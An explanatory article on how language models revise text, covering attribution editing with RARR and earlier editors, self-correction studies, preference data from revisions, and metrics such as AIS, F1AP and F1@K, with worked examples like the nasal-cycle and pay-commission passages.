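# How language models revise text: attribution editing, self-correction and preference data made from revisions

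## What it means for a language model to revise text

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Usually it starts from a question or an instruction and writes an answer. When it revises, it starts from a finished text, sometimes with a comment or a piece of evidence attached, and writes a new version. The text before revision is the *original*. A person, another model or the same model may have written it. The model that rewrites it is the *reviser*, or an *editor* if its builders designed it to make small changes.

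*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of revision. The original text is a short passage about the nasal cycle, in which airflow shifts from one nostril to the other, and it gives the interval between shifts during sleep as about 45 minutes. A web search finds an article that reports about two hours, citing a small study from 2016. The revised passage changes the interval to two hours and keeps the rest of the text the same.

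If a model wrote the original, the 45-minute figure is a *hallucination*, a statement by a model that is false or has no support in the evidence. The revised sentence has *attribution*, meaning an identified source supports it. It may still be false, because the source may be wrong and one small study is weak evidence. If someone stores both passages as answers to the same question and marks the two-hour version as better, the passages form a *preference pair*, a unit of training data used to teach a model to favour one answer over another.

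### Revision, weight editing and retrieval

Revision changes a document but not the model, so the model may well repeat the same mistake in its next answer. *Knowledge editing* changes the model itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) defines it as targeted edits to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, that aim to change one fact without disturbing anything else. A typical goal, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), is to make a model complete "The president of the United States is" with a chosen name. If the edit works, every later user gets that name.

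Retrieval-augmented generation resembles revision, but the model looks up documents first and writes with them in view. This does not guarantee attribution. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such models added material that the documents lacked, ignored the documents or contradicted them. Revision can search for sources after the text is written, so it works on text from any model, including text that already drew on sources.

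Sampling several answers and picking the best is a third method related to revision. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out of its definition because no answer changes. The survey still treats it as a baseline that revision should outperform, since it also uses extra computation to get a better answer.

### Finding the fault, deciding, rewriting

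Any revision system has to find a fault in the original, decide whether to act on it, and rewrite the text. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the model that wrote the original to a patient, the *critic* that examines the text to a doctor, and the rewriting to treatment. The analogy omits the important decision of whether to treat at all.

These three jobs fail separately, though they are easy to confuse because a single instruction ("improve this answer") can start all of them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to reasoning puzzles and asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right. When the researchers instead told a model where the mistake was, its final answers improved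 on all five kinds of puzzle, so the weakness of the models of 2023 was in finding the mistake.

A model can fail to correct a text even when it is given a complete and accurate list of the faults. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that list every remaining violation of a mechanical requirement, such as an exact word count, and gave 19 models up to eight revisions to comply. Averaged over three families of requirement, success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size explains only part of the spread. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, slightly more than the far larger Llama 3.1 70B at 72.6%, and Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%.

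*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) isolates the decision to keep an original answer or replace it with a revision. A system can keep every original, accept every revision, or use a *gate*, a small classifier that looks at the original answers and picks which ones to send back for a second pass. When the open model Qwen2.5-7B answered yes/no reading questions, keeping every original gave 80.8% accuracy. The same revision procedure lowered accuracy to 72.3% when every revision was accepted and raised it to 86.0% when the gate chose which answers to revise. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, and for some other combinations of model and task, revising every answer worked best.

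*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that separates finding errors from correcting them. A critic splits an answer into single-fact claims, searches for evidence on each, and flags those it finds to be false or unverified. A second model uses the flagged claims to rewrite the answer. The system keeps the rewrite only if the share of supported claims has risen.

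### Where the fault report comes from

The report of what is wrong can come from several places:

- The model itself. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has one model alternate between criticising its answer and rewriting it.
- Retrieved evidence, like the article on the nasal cycle.
- A tool. A code interpreter returns an error message; a word counter returns the exact surplus.
- Another model. Much of the early work that Kamoi and colleagues survey used small models with special training to correct large commercial ones.
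- A person, who may do no more than complain in the next message of a chat.

Complaints of that last kind help models revise answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had models revise the answer with and without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved it in 26% and 53%. The exact sizes of these gains are somewhat uncertain, because another model did the grading and agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, and simulated comments helped there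 too.

A model is the most readily available critic of its own text, but a doubtful one, partly because its corrections depend on who appears to have written the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 makes 3 when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. Since the models could correct the same errors when they came from the user, ignorance can't be the explanation for much of the gap. However, planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's,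 the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The rest may include many errors that the models could not have recognised, whoever appeared to have written them.

### Unaided and guided revision

In *unaided revision*, called *intrinsic self-correction* in papers, the model gets no evidence, tool results or outside comments. It may still critique its own answer first, since the critique brings in nothing from outside. In *guided revision*, the model is told what is wrong. Some cases fall in between. For example, a model may receive a relevant article with no comment and have to work out for itself whether the text conflicts with the article.

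Whether a model receives outside feedback affects what an experiment can prove. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that improvement after such feedback does not show that the model could have noticed its mistake alone. A failed software test is one example of outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues add that some comparisons are unfair because the model can use a search engine only when revising. These studies report a large improvement over the original answer, but the model could have searched before writing that answer, so the improvement may come mostly from search rather than revision.

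By mid-2024, Kamoi and colleagues had found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to revise its own text without outside help worked on general tasks, except on those unusually well suited to it. Results from newer models weaken that conclusion somewhat. In 2026, Stav and colleagues reported gains, most consistently on logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

### History: from trained editors to prompts

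The first neural models for correcting facts needed training examples, but false sentences paired with their corrections were rare. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) trained a system without such pairs, which later papers call EFEC. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of 185,000 claims, most of them with evidence from Wikipedia and a label for whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. They blanked out some of the words in each claim and trained a model to restore them using the evidence. To correct a new claim, a *masker* blanks out the words that seem responsible for the error, and the trained model fills the gaps with words that fit the evidence.

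Thorne and Vlachos also saw that requiring evidence to support a revision is too weak a goal. "France is in South America" could become "France is a republic", which is supported by evidence but doesn't correct the error. They wanted "France is in Europe". Human raters therefore judged whether each output was intelligible, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it corrected the error. The best model trained without corrections fixed the error in 40.0% of claims. A model trained on true corrections, which they recovered from FEVER's construction records, did so in 48.9% with retrieved evidence and 68.9% with hand-picked evidence, so poor retrieval lowered the correction rate more than missing training data did.

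Many of EFEC's failures began with the masker. Given a claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the masker blanked out nearly everything except the wrong year, so the error remained even when the evidence was good.

Wikipedia is another source of examples because it keeps old versions of its articles. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021) set the task of updating an outdated article from new information. It compared snapshots of English Wikipedia taken months apart, using changes to an article's introduction as the target and new mentions of its subject elsewhere in Wikipedia as the evidence. This gave over 170,000 training and test examples with no human labelling. The method was noisy. Only about a third of the updates had supporting evidence by the paper's matching rule, and a model trained on unsupported additions may learn to make things up. For the final test, annotators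 spent roughly 500 hours removing unsupported claims from 914 examples.

The editing model EDIT5 writes a short code for each sentence it leaves unchanged and writes out in full only the new ones. On the articles checked by hand, the largest version made correct and supported updates half the time. Invented or wrong numbers and dates were among the main errors.

*PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model intended as a general writing partner. The name stands for plan, edit, explain, repeat. The model generates or receives a plan such as "fix grammar errors", makes the edit, can explain it, and repeats the process until the text stops changing. It was trained on about five million Wikipedia edits, using the comments that editors leave beside their changes as stand-ins for plans and explanations.

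Few other places keep such records. The web crawls used to train most language models capture pages as they stood on one day, without earlier drafts. PEER's editing skill also transferred poorly to other sites. On a score for how closely the model's changes match a human editor's, it got 26.2 on Wikipedia and 4.4 on a gardening forum. Schick and colleagues responded by training a second model to turn a finished text into a plausible worse draft. They then trained PEER to turn these invented drafts back into the finished texts, which raised the gardening score to 8.1, a large relative gain but still a low score.

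Prompting lets a large enough model revise text without anyone first collecting thousands of example edits on the same subject. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives a model at the time of use, and the model can pick up a task from an instruction and a few worked examples in it. RARR, which searches the web and then edits a text to fit what it finds, needed only a handful of such examples; six were enough for one of its steps. Pan and colleagues point out that correcting finished text also requires no access to the model's weights, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

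Prompting at first let one model attempt many kinds of edit without anyone collecting training data for them, but large prompted models did not always outperform trained editors. In Schick and colleagues' own comparison, a trained editor called PEER, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 43.6 across six editing tasks, on a scale that compares the words added, deleted and kept with those in a human edit. InstructGPT, a general model with 175 billion parameters working from instructions alone, averaged 39.4, and returning the original unchanged scored 28.9. InstructGPT scored slightly higher than PEER on grammar, on simplifying sentences and on edits for fluency and clarity. It scored lower on the two tasks that came with supporting documents, and trailed most on removing biased wording from sentences (33.9 against 56.6).

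Language models revise text for three main purposes. The first is factual support, where the model corrects a text to match the evidence or removes claims the evidence doesn't support. The second is to improve general quality and style, for example by making sentences clearer or changing the tone. The third is to produce training data, in which case the revised text may never reach a reader. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and the rewrites are then used to train a model.

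## How to tell whether a revision is better

Gao and colleagues score a revision for attribution (how well sources support the new text) and for preservation (how much of the original it keeps), then combine the two scores. Both are needed because an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole text with a web page it had just retrieved, or perfect preservation by leaving the text unchanged, mistakes included. The method doesn't require anyone to write an ideal correction for comparison, so it works on almost any kind of text.

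### Attribution

The human measure is called AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources", and comes from a 2021 framework by Rashkin and colleagues. A rater asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to this evidence, ..." followed by the text. In its original form, a whole passage passes or fails. Gao and colleagues apply the test to one sentence at a time, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and take the average:

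attribution(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

Here y is the revised text and A is the evidence, at most five short snippets.

A sentence gets 0 if the evidence supports only part of it. Raters may use the surrounding text to work out who "he" is, but not to fill gaps in the evidence. In one example from their instructions, the passage states that South Carolina won the 2017 women's college basketball tournament. The evidence covers the team's win over Mississippi State for its first national championship but doesn't give the year, so the sentence fails. After a pilot with three raters per example, one person rated each example, so individual scores are less certain than averages.

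Human rating is slow, so during development the researchers used an automatic version, auto-AIS. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For each sentence, the program keeps the highest probability that any snippet e achieves:

auto-AIS(y, A) = average over s in y of [ max over e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

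Auto-AIS gives each sentence the score from its best snippet, then averages these scores, so a text with two sentences scoring 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55. Before scoring, another model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. Auto-AIS had a correlation of 0.74 with the human scores, but it tended to be lenient, accepting some sentences that raters had rejected.

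### Preservation and F1AP

For preservation, raters first judge whether the revision keeps the *intent* of the original completely, somewhat or not at all. "Completely" scores 1 and the other two answers score 0. Raters compare the topic, the amount of detail and the style. They ignore differences of fact, because otherwise every factual correction would count as a loss of intent. For example, two passages that put the budget of Britain's health service at £176.5bn and £118bn have the same intent.

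A revision can keep the intent and still reword everything for no reason. To catch this, Gao and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, Lev(x, y), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original x into the revision y:

edit-distance preservation = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

The result is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the edits are at least as many as the characters in the original. Multiplying it by the intent score gives overall preservation, which is zero whenever the intent has changed. The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation:

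F1AP = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the pasted web page gets 0. An unedited text can still score well, because its preservation is 1. If its attribution is a, its F1AP is 2a/(1 + a), which is 0.67 for a text that is half supported. An F1AP score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the unedited text. A score of 1 is also not a realistic target for flawed text. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was 88%, which gives an F1AP of about 0.94.

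### The pay-commission example

A passage from Gao and colleagues shows how attribution is calculated. Its first sentence names Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as head of India's 7th central pay commission. According to its second sentence, the commission "was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016". The evidence confirms Mathur and 2014 but dates the report to November 2015. It fully supports only one of the two sentences, so attribution is 50%.

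RARR changes 2016 to 2015, which raises attribution to 100%. The edit substitutes one character in a text of 131, so preservation is 1 − 1/131, or about 0.99.

EFEC, the trained editor from 2021, reduces the passage to "The 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014." This is fully attributable, but it omits Mathur and the report, and human raters gave it 0 for preservation. The third system, LaMDA, is a Google dialogue model that searches for evidence and rewrites its draft. It produces a chatty sentence about the commission's advice on minimum pay, beginning "I heard", and scores 0 for both attribution and preservation.

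| Version | Attribution | Preservation | F1AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| RARR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 (rounded) |
| EFEC | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| LaMDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human intent rating matters a great deal here. EFEC's version is 72 edits from the original, so edit distance alone would give it a preservation score of 0.45 and an F1AP of 0.62, only a little worse than leaving the passage unchanged. Neither baseline was built for this task, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. EFEC was trained only on single sentences, which probably explains why it merges two into one.

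Scoring by sentence can miss a new error in a sentence that already contains one, as the same passage shows. If an editor leaves the wrong 2016 in place and changes the correct 2014 to 2013, attribution stays at 50% because the second sentence was already failing. Preservation barely falls, because raters ignore factual differences when they judge intent and the edit changes only one character. F1AP therefore drops only from 0.667 to 0.665, although the text now has two wrong dates instead of one. Sentence-level scoring assumes that each sentence makes a single factual claim, which the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists among the limitations of sentence-level auto-AIS.

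### Counting claims in long answers

The usual remedy is to split a text into *atomic claims*, short statements that carry one fact each. The pay-commission passage claims that Mathur headed the commission, that it was created in 2014, and that it reported in 2016. Two of these three claims are right in the original and only one is right after the imaginary bad edit, so counting correct claims makes the harm visible.

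For long answers, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a set of formulas that they credit to Wei and colleagues (2024). If an answer has n claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

factual precision = S / n

A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or if the search finds nothing about it. The easy way to raise precision is to delete, because an answer reduced to one safe claim scores 1. The formulas therefore add a recall term, in which K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

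recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

If an answer has ten claims, seven of them supported, and K is 10, then precision, recall and F1@K are all 0.7. Cutting the answer to two supported claims raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.2 and F1@K to 0.33. The choice of K affects recall and F1@K, and it is partly arbitrary. In the experiments with FACTCORRECTOR, K was the median number of claims in the dataset.

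F1@K still depends only on how many supported claims there are, not on which ones, so a reviser could replace five true claims with five different true ones without lowering the score. This is a practical concern. When people checked 30 of FACTCORRECTOR's corrections by hand, 60.9% of the claims that had been correct in the original were kept intact and 27.7% were lost. The automatic scores from that work are also somewhat circular, since the program that scores the corrected answers also finds the faults for the reviser to fix.

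Long answers need more evidence, and auto-AIS has a loophole there. It takes the maximum over all snippets, so adding another snippet can raise the score but never lower it, and a system can improve its result by piling up search results. In response, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, added a score for evidence precision when they introduced a system called FIDES. Their printed formula doesn't quite match their explanation of it, but the explanation amounts to this:

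evidence precision = tokens in snippets that entail at least one sentence / tokens in all snippets

Auto-AIS serves as the matching recall, and another harmonic mean combines it with evidence precision. Both measures are necessary. With GPT-3.5 on one question set, using the whole answer as a search query gave a precision of 0.887 but a recall of only 0.612, because the pages it found were relevant but covered only some of the facts. On 50 samples from each of three datasets, evidence precision correlated with human judgment at 0.81 to 0.90, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for auto-AIS. However, evidence precision scores the evidence, so two systems with the same revised text can get very different results.

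### Checklists and model judges

Revisions that aren't about facts can be graded with a checklist. A person, a program or a model decides how far the text meets each specific requirement on a list and adds up the marks, often with weights. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) score recipes in a similar way. A program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips from the edited recipe and compares them with the original's, weighting them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect it. A low mark on a checklist points to a particular fault, but somebody has to write the list and choose the weights, and the grading misses any fault that isn't on the list.

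A pairwise judge is a language model that reads two versions and picks the better one. It needs no list of things to check, so it is cheap and works for almost anything, including tone. But its verdict can depend on the order of the two texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this *position bias* at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. A test that always shows the original first therefore can't separate the effect of position from a difference in quality. The guide advises judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three judges on deliberately misleading pairs, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o.

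The other well-known bias is towards longer answers, but recent results conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says judges systematically prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in its 21 judges, which all scored below 0.011 on a standard set of chat questions, roughly a tenth of the effects found in 2023 studies. The paper warns against generalising from one rubric and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. When one answer was an inflated version of the other, three judges favoured the longer text, Claude slightly favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

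Part of the conflict may come from treating all extra words alike. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges on statements with and without an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. Obvious filler made judges less likely to prefer a text, but a clause that seemed substantive could make them more likely to prefer it. The second effect is more worrying for revision, since a reviser can easily add a confident clause without adding any information. Correcting for the bias statistically can also make results worse if the judge barely has it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the share of the best items identified from 0.93 to 0.87.

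### Where the scores mislead

A sentence can be fully attributed and still be wrong, because the paper's rules require only one supporting source, no matter how many others contradict it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names California as the state that produces the most peaches. A search using the sentence itself found an article that supported it. A search using a neutral question, which state produces the most peaches, found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California. If the newer article is right, the system that used the neutral question made the text more accurate but got a lower F1AP because it had to change more.

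Some sentences need no source. "I agree" still counts against a text in this scheme, and "Video games require electricity" may too, since few web pages state it. An editor optimized only for a high attribution score might therefore delete both.

Edit distance has the opposite weakness, because it measures the amount of change and not its importance. If an answer rests on a false premise, the right revision may be to rewrite all of it, and preservation then falls towards zero. But changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a 1,000-character recipe alters only one character, so preservation would be 0.999. Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg would score lower, although the amount is the same.

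Automatic attribution scorers also work better on some datasets than on others. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) compared eight of them with human labels. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One NLI model scored 0.90 on short claims, the best of the eight, but only 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording and meaning, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers.

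Length alone can't explain the reversal, because the same NLI model was the best on another set of long answers. The result also doesn't rule out NLI models in general. MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against evidence, reached 0.85 where the other model failed, and was the safest single choice overall. A prompted language model also avoided the failure, at about 100 times the cost, but it wasn't always the best. The eight tested did not include the NLI model used in auto-AIS, so the 0.74 correlation still holds for the data on which it was measured, but the audit is a good reason not to assume it holds for other data.

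General-purpose scores do worse still at detecting damage to working documents. Laban and colleagues built special scoring programs, like the recipe one, for 52 kinds of document, from accounts to sheet music. They checked whether generic methods gave similar results on 9,851 edited documents. The most informative cases were the roughly 4,600 whose length stayed within 20% of the original, since any method can detect that a document has lost half its text. On these, the best generic method was to use GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026, as a judge. Its rank correlation with the special scores was 0.474, which corresponds to about 22% of the variance. Edit distance and other measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40. BERTScore, which could process only the beginning of most documents, reached 0.28.

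The paper's headline finding that generic methods capture at most 25% of the variance applies only to this harder subset. On the full sample, the GPT 5.4 judge had a correlation of 0.634, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance. Edit distance gave low scores to documents with harmless changes of form, while the model judges gave overly high scores to documents that looked intact but contained serious errors.

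All these figures assume that the special scoring programs are correct. The researchers tested the programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion, but they did not compare the scores with human ratings in this experiment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the programs rather than errors by the judge.

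## Searching for evidence and then editing with RARR

Gao and colleagues designed RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) to do well on both attribution and preservation, which they measured with scores developed alongside the system. RARR returns the revised passage and an *attribution report*, a list of up to five web snippets meant to support the passage.

RARR uses PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 540 billion parameters, for most of its steps. The researchers prompted PaLM rather than training it for the task, with one prompt for asking questions, one for spotting disagreement and one for editing. Each prompt holds six to eight worked examples followed by the new case, and PaLM continues the pattern.

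The nasal-cycle passage is the first worked example in all three prompts, so the researchers wrote its questions, verdict and correction themselves. The example shows what RARR should do at each stage, but it isn't evidence that PaLM does it.

### Finding evidence

The original passage claims that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, that it switches about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that the process is called the nasal cycle.

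RARR first has PaLM write questions to check the passage. The worked example has four, one for each claim: whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often it switches, why it switches, and what the nasal cycle is. A single attempt may overlook a claim, so RARR samples the questions three times, with some randomness, and pools the results. When the passage is a reply in a conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier turns, because the reply may refer to someone only as "he".

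RARR sends each question to Google Search and takes the first five pages. It cuts each page into overlapping snippets by sliding a four-sentence window down the page, breaking at headings. A much smaller model then scores how relevant each snippet is to the question, and RARR keeps only the highest-scoring one. For the question about how often the nostrils switch, it keeps a snippet from a Live Science article that gives the interval as about two hours.

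The choice of search engine hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced Google with Microsoft's Bing, the results differed by less than 1%.

### Checking and editing

RARR starts from the original text and works through the question-snippet pairs one at a time. For each pair, PaLM judges whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the question, writing out the answer before it gives a verdict. If they agree, RARR leaves the text unchanged and moves on to the next pair. For the question about how often the nostrils switch, the snippet implies two hours and the text implies 45 minutes, so they disagree.

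After a disagreement, PaLM gets the editing prompt. PaLM first identifies the error, here the 45-minute interval, and then writes out the whole passage with a correction. Identifying the error first helps PaLM leave the rest unchanged. Only "45 minutes" changes, to "2 hours". That takes seven single-character edits in a passage of 170 characters, so preservation is about 0.96.

PaLM occasionally rewrote a passage so heavily that it resembled the snippet more than the original. RARR therefore rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. A single edit can replace a date, a name or a short phrase but can't rewrite a paragraph, though several edits can add up.

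RARR compares each new pair with the edited text so far. If two snippets give different answers on the same point, the later one can overwrite a correction based on the earlier one, so the result depends on the order of the questions. RARR has no step for weighing one source against another, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't deal with conflicting evidence.

### Choosing the snippets for the report

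By the end, RARR may have collected more than five snippets. It tries every set of up to five and keeps the set A with the highest coverage:

coverage(A) = sum over questions q of [ max over e in A of relevance(q, e) ]

Here relevance(q, e) is the smaller model's score for snippet e on question q. Only the best snippet for each question counts, so a second snippet on a point the set already covers adds little. The four questions about the nasal cycle produce at most four snippets, which all fit. For a passage with ten questions, RARR has to leave some snippets out unless they overlap.

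The formula measures whether the snippets address the questions, but not whether they support the final text. If RARR rejected an edit for being too long, for example, the report could include a snippet that contradicts the text.

The procedure also requires many model calls. If the three samples produce the same four questions about the nasal cycle, RARR calls PaLM eight times: three times to generate questions, four times to check for disagreement and once to edit. A longer passage with a dozen questions needs at least 15 calls before any editing.

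### Why two hours is still wrong

The study behind the Live Science article shows that the corrected sentence is still false. In *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle*, Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2016) used a wearable device to record airflow in each nostril of 33 healthy people for 24 hours. One nostril stayed dominant for an average of 2.02 hours while people were awake and 4.5 hours while they slept. Since the passage is about sleep, two hours is closer to the truth than 45 minutes but still less than half the measured average.

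The error began with the question "How often do your nostrils switch?", which leaves out sleep. The snippet retrieved for it doesn't mention sleep either, so the disagreement check compared a figure for sleep with a general average. For the same reason, a strict rater might not even count the new sentence as fully supported.

### The test against two earlier revisers

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on three kinds of passage, with 150 test passages of each kind:

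- Factual answers that PaLM wrote to questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. One describes a British television comedy, its channel, its first broadcast and its producers.
- Chains of reasoning that PaLM wrote for StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps. One gives the heights of Mount Wycheproof (70 metres) and Everest, and concludes that Edmund Hillary would have found the former a breeze.
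- Replies from LaMDA in conversations from a dataset called QReCC. These depend heavily on what came before.

The RARR paper compares RARR with LaMDA's own reviser and with EFEC, an editor that Thorne and Vlachos trained on single-sentence claims. It uses the version of EFEC trained on true corrections, which rewrites a claim directly instead of blanking out words first. EFEC normally looks for evidence in Wikipedia, but here it was given RARR's snippets, so the comparison between EFEC and RARR tests their editing rather than their search. EFEC reads all the snippets at once, while RARR takes them one by one.

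*LaMDA* (2022) describes a model that learned to revise its replies by imitating crowdworkers. The crowdworkers read the model's replies, looked up doubtful claims with a search tool, and rewrote the replies to include claims with good sources. LaMDA drafts a reply, then writes either a search query or a final answer to the user, repeating this second step until it produces an answer or reaches a limit on searches.

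One example shows why this scores badly on preservation. A user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft reply adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. That can hardly be true, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The search finds nothing about an influence on Miró, but it does find that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and the final reply mentions that instead. This is sensible in a conversation, but it replaces the claim with a different one.

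Human raters judged attribution and intent. The table gives all scores as percentages. Gao and colleagues don't report F1AP for the unedited text, but you can calculate it from the attribution score before editing, with preservation at 100.

| Passages | Reviser | Attribution before → after | Intent kept | F1AP unedited → revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 52.3 → 57.0 |
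| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 52.3 → 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 30.9 → 24.7 |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 39.4 → 45.9 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 39.4 → 7.1 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 27.3 → 29.6 |
| Dialogue | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 23.3 → 41.5 |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.3 → 31.9 |
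| Dialogue | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 27.6 → 15.5 |

RARR raised attribution by 7 to 15.1 points and kept the intent of at least 90% of passages. (The paper's text gives the largest gain as 13.7 points, but its results table gives 15.1.) EFEC raised attribution more on every dataset, by up to 35.5 points, but kept the intent of only 6% to 40% of passages. It often condensed a passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, which made the passage easier to support.

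RARR was the only one of the three systems to improve on the unedited text's F1AP score for every kind of passage, though it gained less than five points on factual answers. EFEC and LaMDA both lowered the score on factual answers, and EFEC lowered the score on reasoning passages from 39.4 to 7.1.

The comparison favours RARR in some ways. RARR limits the size of its edits, which guarantees a minimum level of preservation, and the other two systems had no such limit. LaMDA's reviser also takes a conversation as input, so for the factual and reasoning passages the researchers had to invent a user who said "Tell me something interesting." They don't claim that RARR is the best possible method.

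Before editing, the evidence RARR found supported 35.4% of sentences in the factual answers, while the evidence LaMDA found for the same answers supported 18.3%. This 17-point difference is more than twice the 8 points RARR gained by editing. For reasoning passages, the difference between the two systems' evidence was also slightly larger than the gain from editing. But for dialogue, LaMDA's evidence supported slightly more of the unedited replies, and RARR's gain from editing was larger than for the other two kinds of text.

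### What each part contributes

To see which parts of RARR mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. They scored these variants automatically and measured preservation only by edit distance, so the F1AP scores are higher than those from human raters. In the automatic scoring, full RARR gets 67.2 on factual answers, 59.6 on reasoning and 42.2 on dialogue.

Most of these numbers come from a single run. Three repeated runs on the factual answers gave a standard deviation of 1.0 for F1AP, so differences of about one point may be due to chance.

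The disagreement check clearly helped on one of the three datasets. Without it, PaLM has to edit the text for every snippet, whether or not anything is wrong. On factual answers, F1AP fell to 62.2, barely above the 61.7 that the unedited text would get. Preservation fell, as expected, but so did attribution after editing (from 53.7 to 49.9), so some of the forced edits must have damaged sentences that had support. On dialogue, F1AP fell by about two points. On reasoning, it didn't change, because higher attribution offset the extra changes to the text.

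Using a smaller PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, for both writing questions and editing lowered F1AP to 64.5 on factual answers, 54.1 on reasoning passages and 32.5 on dialogue. Gao and colleagues conclude that size matters more for the editor than for the question writer, because shrinking only the question writer lowered F1AP only slightly on factual answers (to 66.9) and dialogue (to 40.4). The reasoning passages don't fit this conclusion, since shrinking the question writer accounted for 4.0 of the 5.5 points lost on them.

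RARR's design did not depend on PaLM in particular. RARR scored slightly better on all three datasets when it used GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, with slightly adjusted prompts.

Writing search questions takes three calls to a large model, so RARR also tests simpler queries. Using the whole passage as one query worked badly because the pages it found didn't focus on the doubtful parts. On factual answers and reasoning, using each sentence as a query scored 67.1 and 60.1, about as well as using questions. On dialogue it scored only 29.4, probably because a sentence such as "In 1810 he moved to Manchester" is a poor query without the context that identifies "he".

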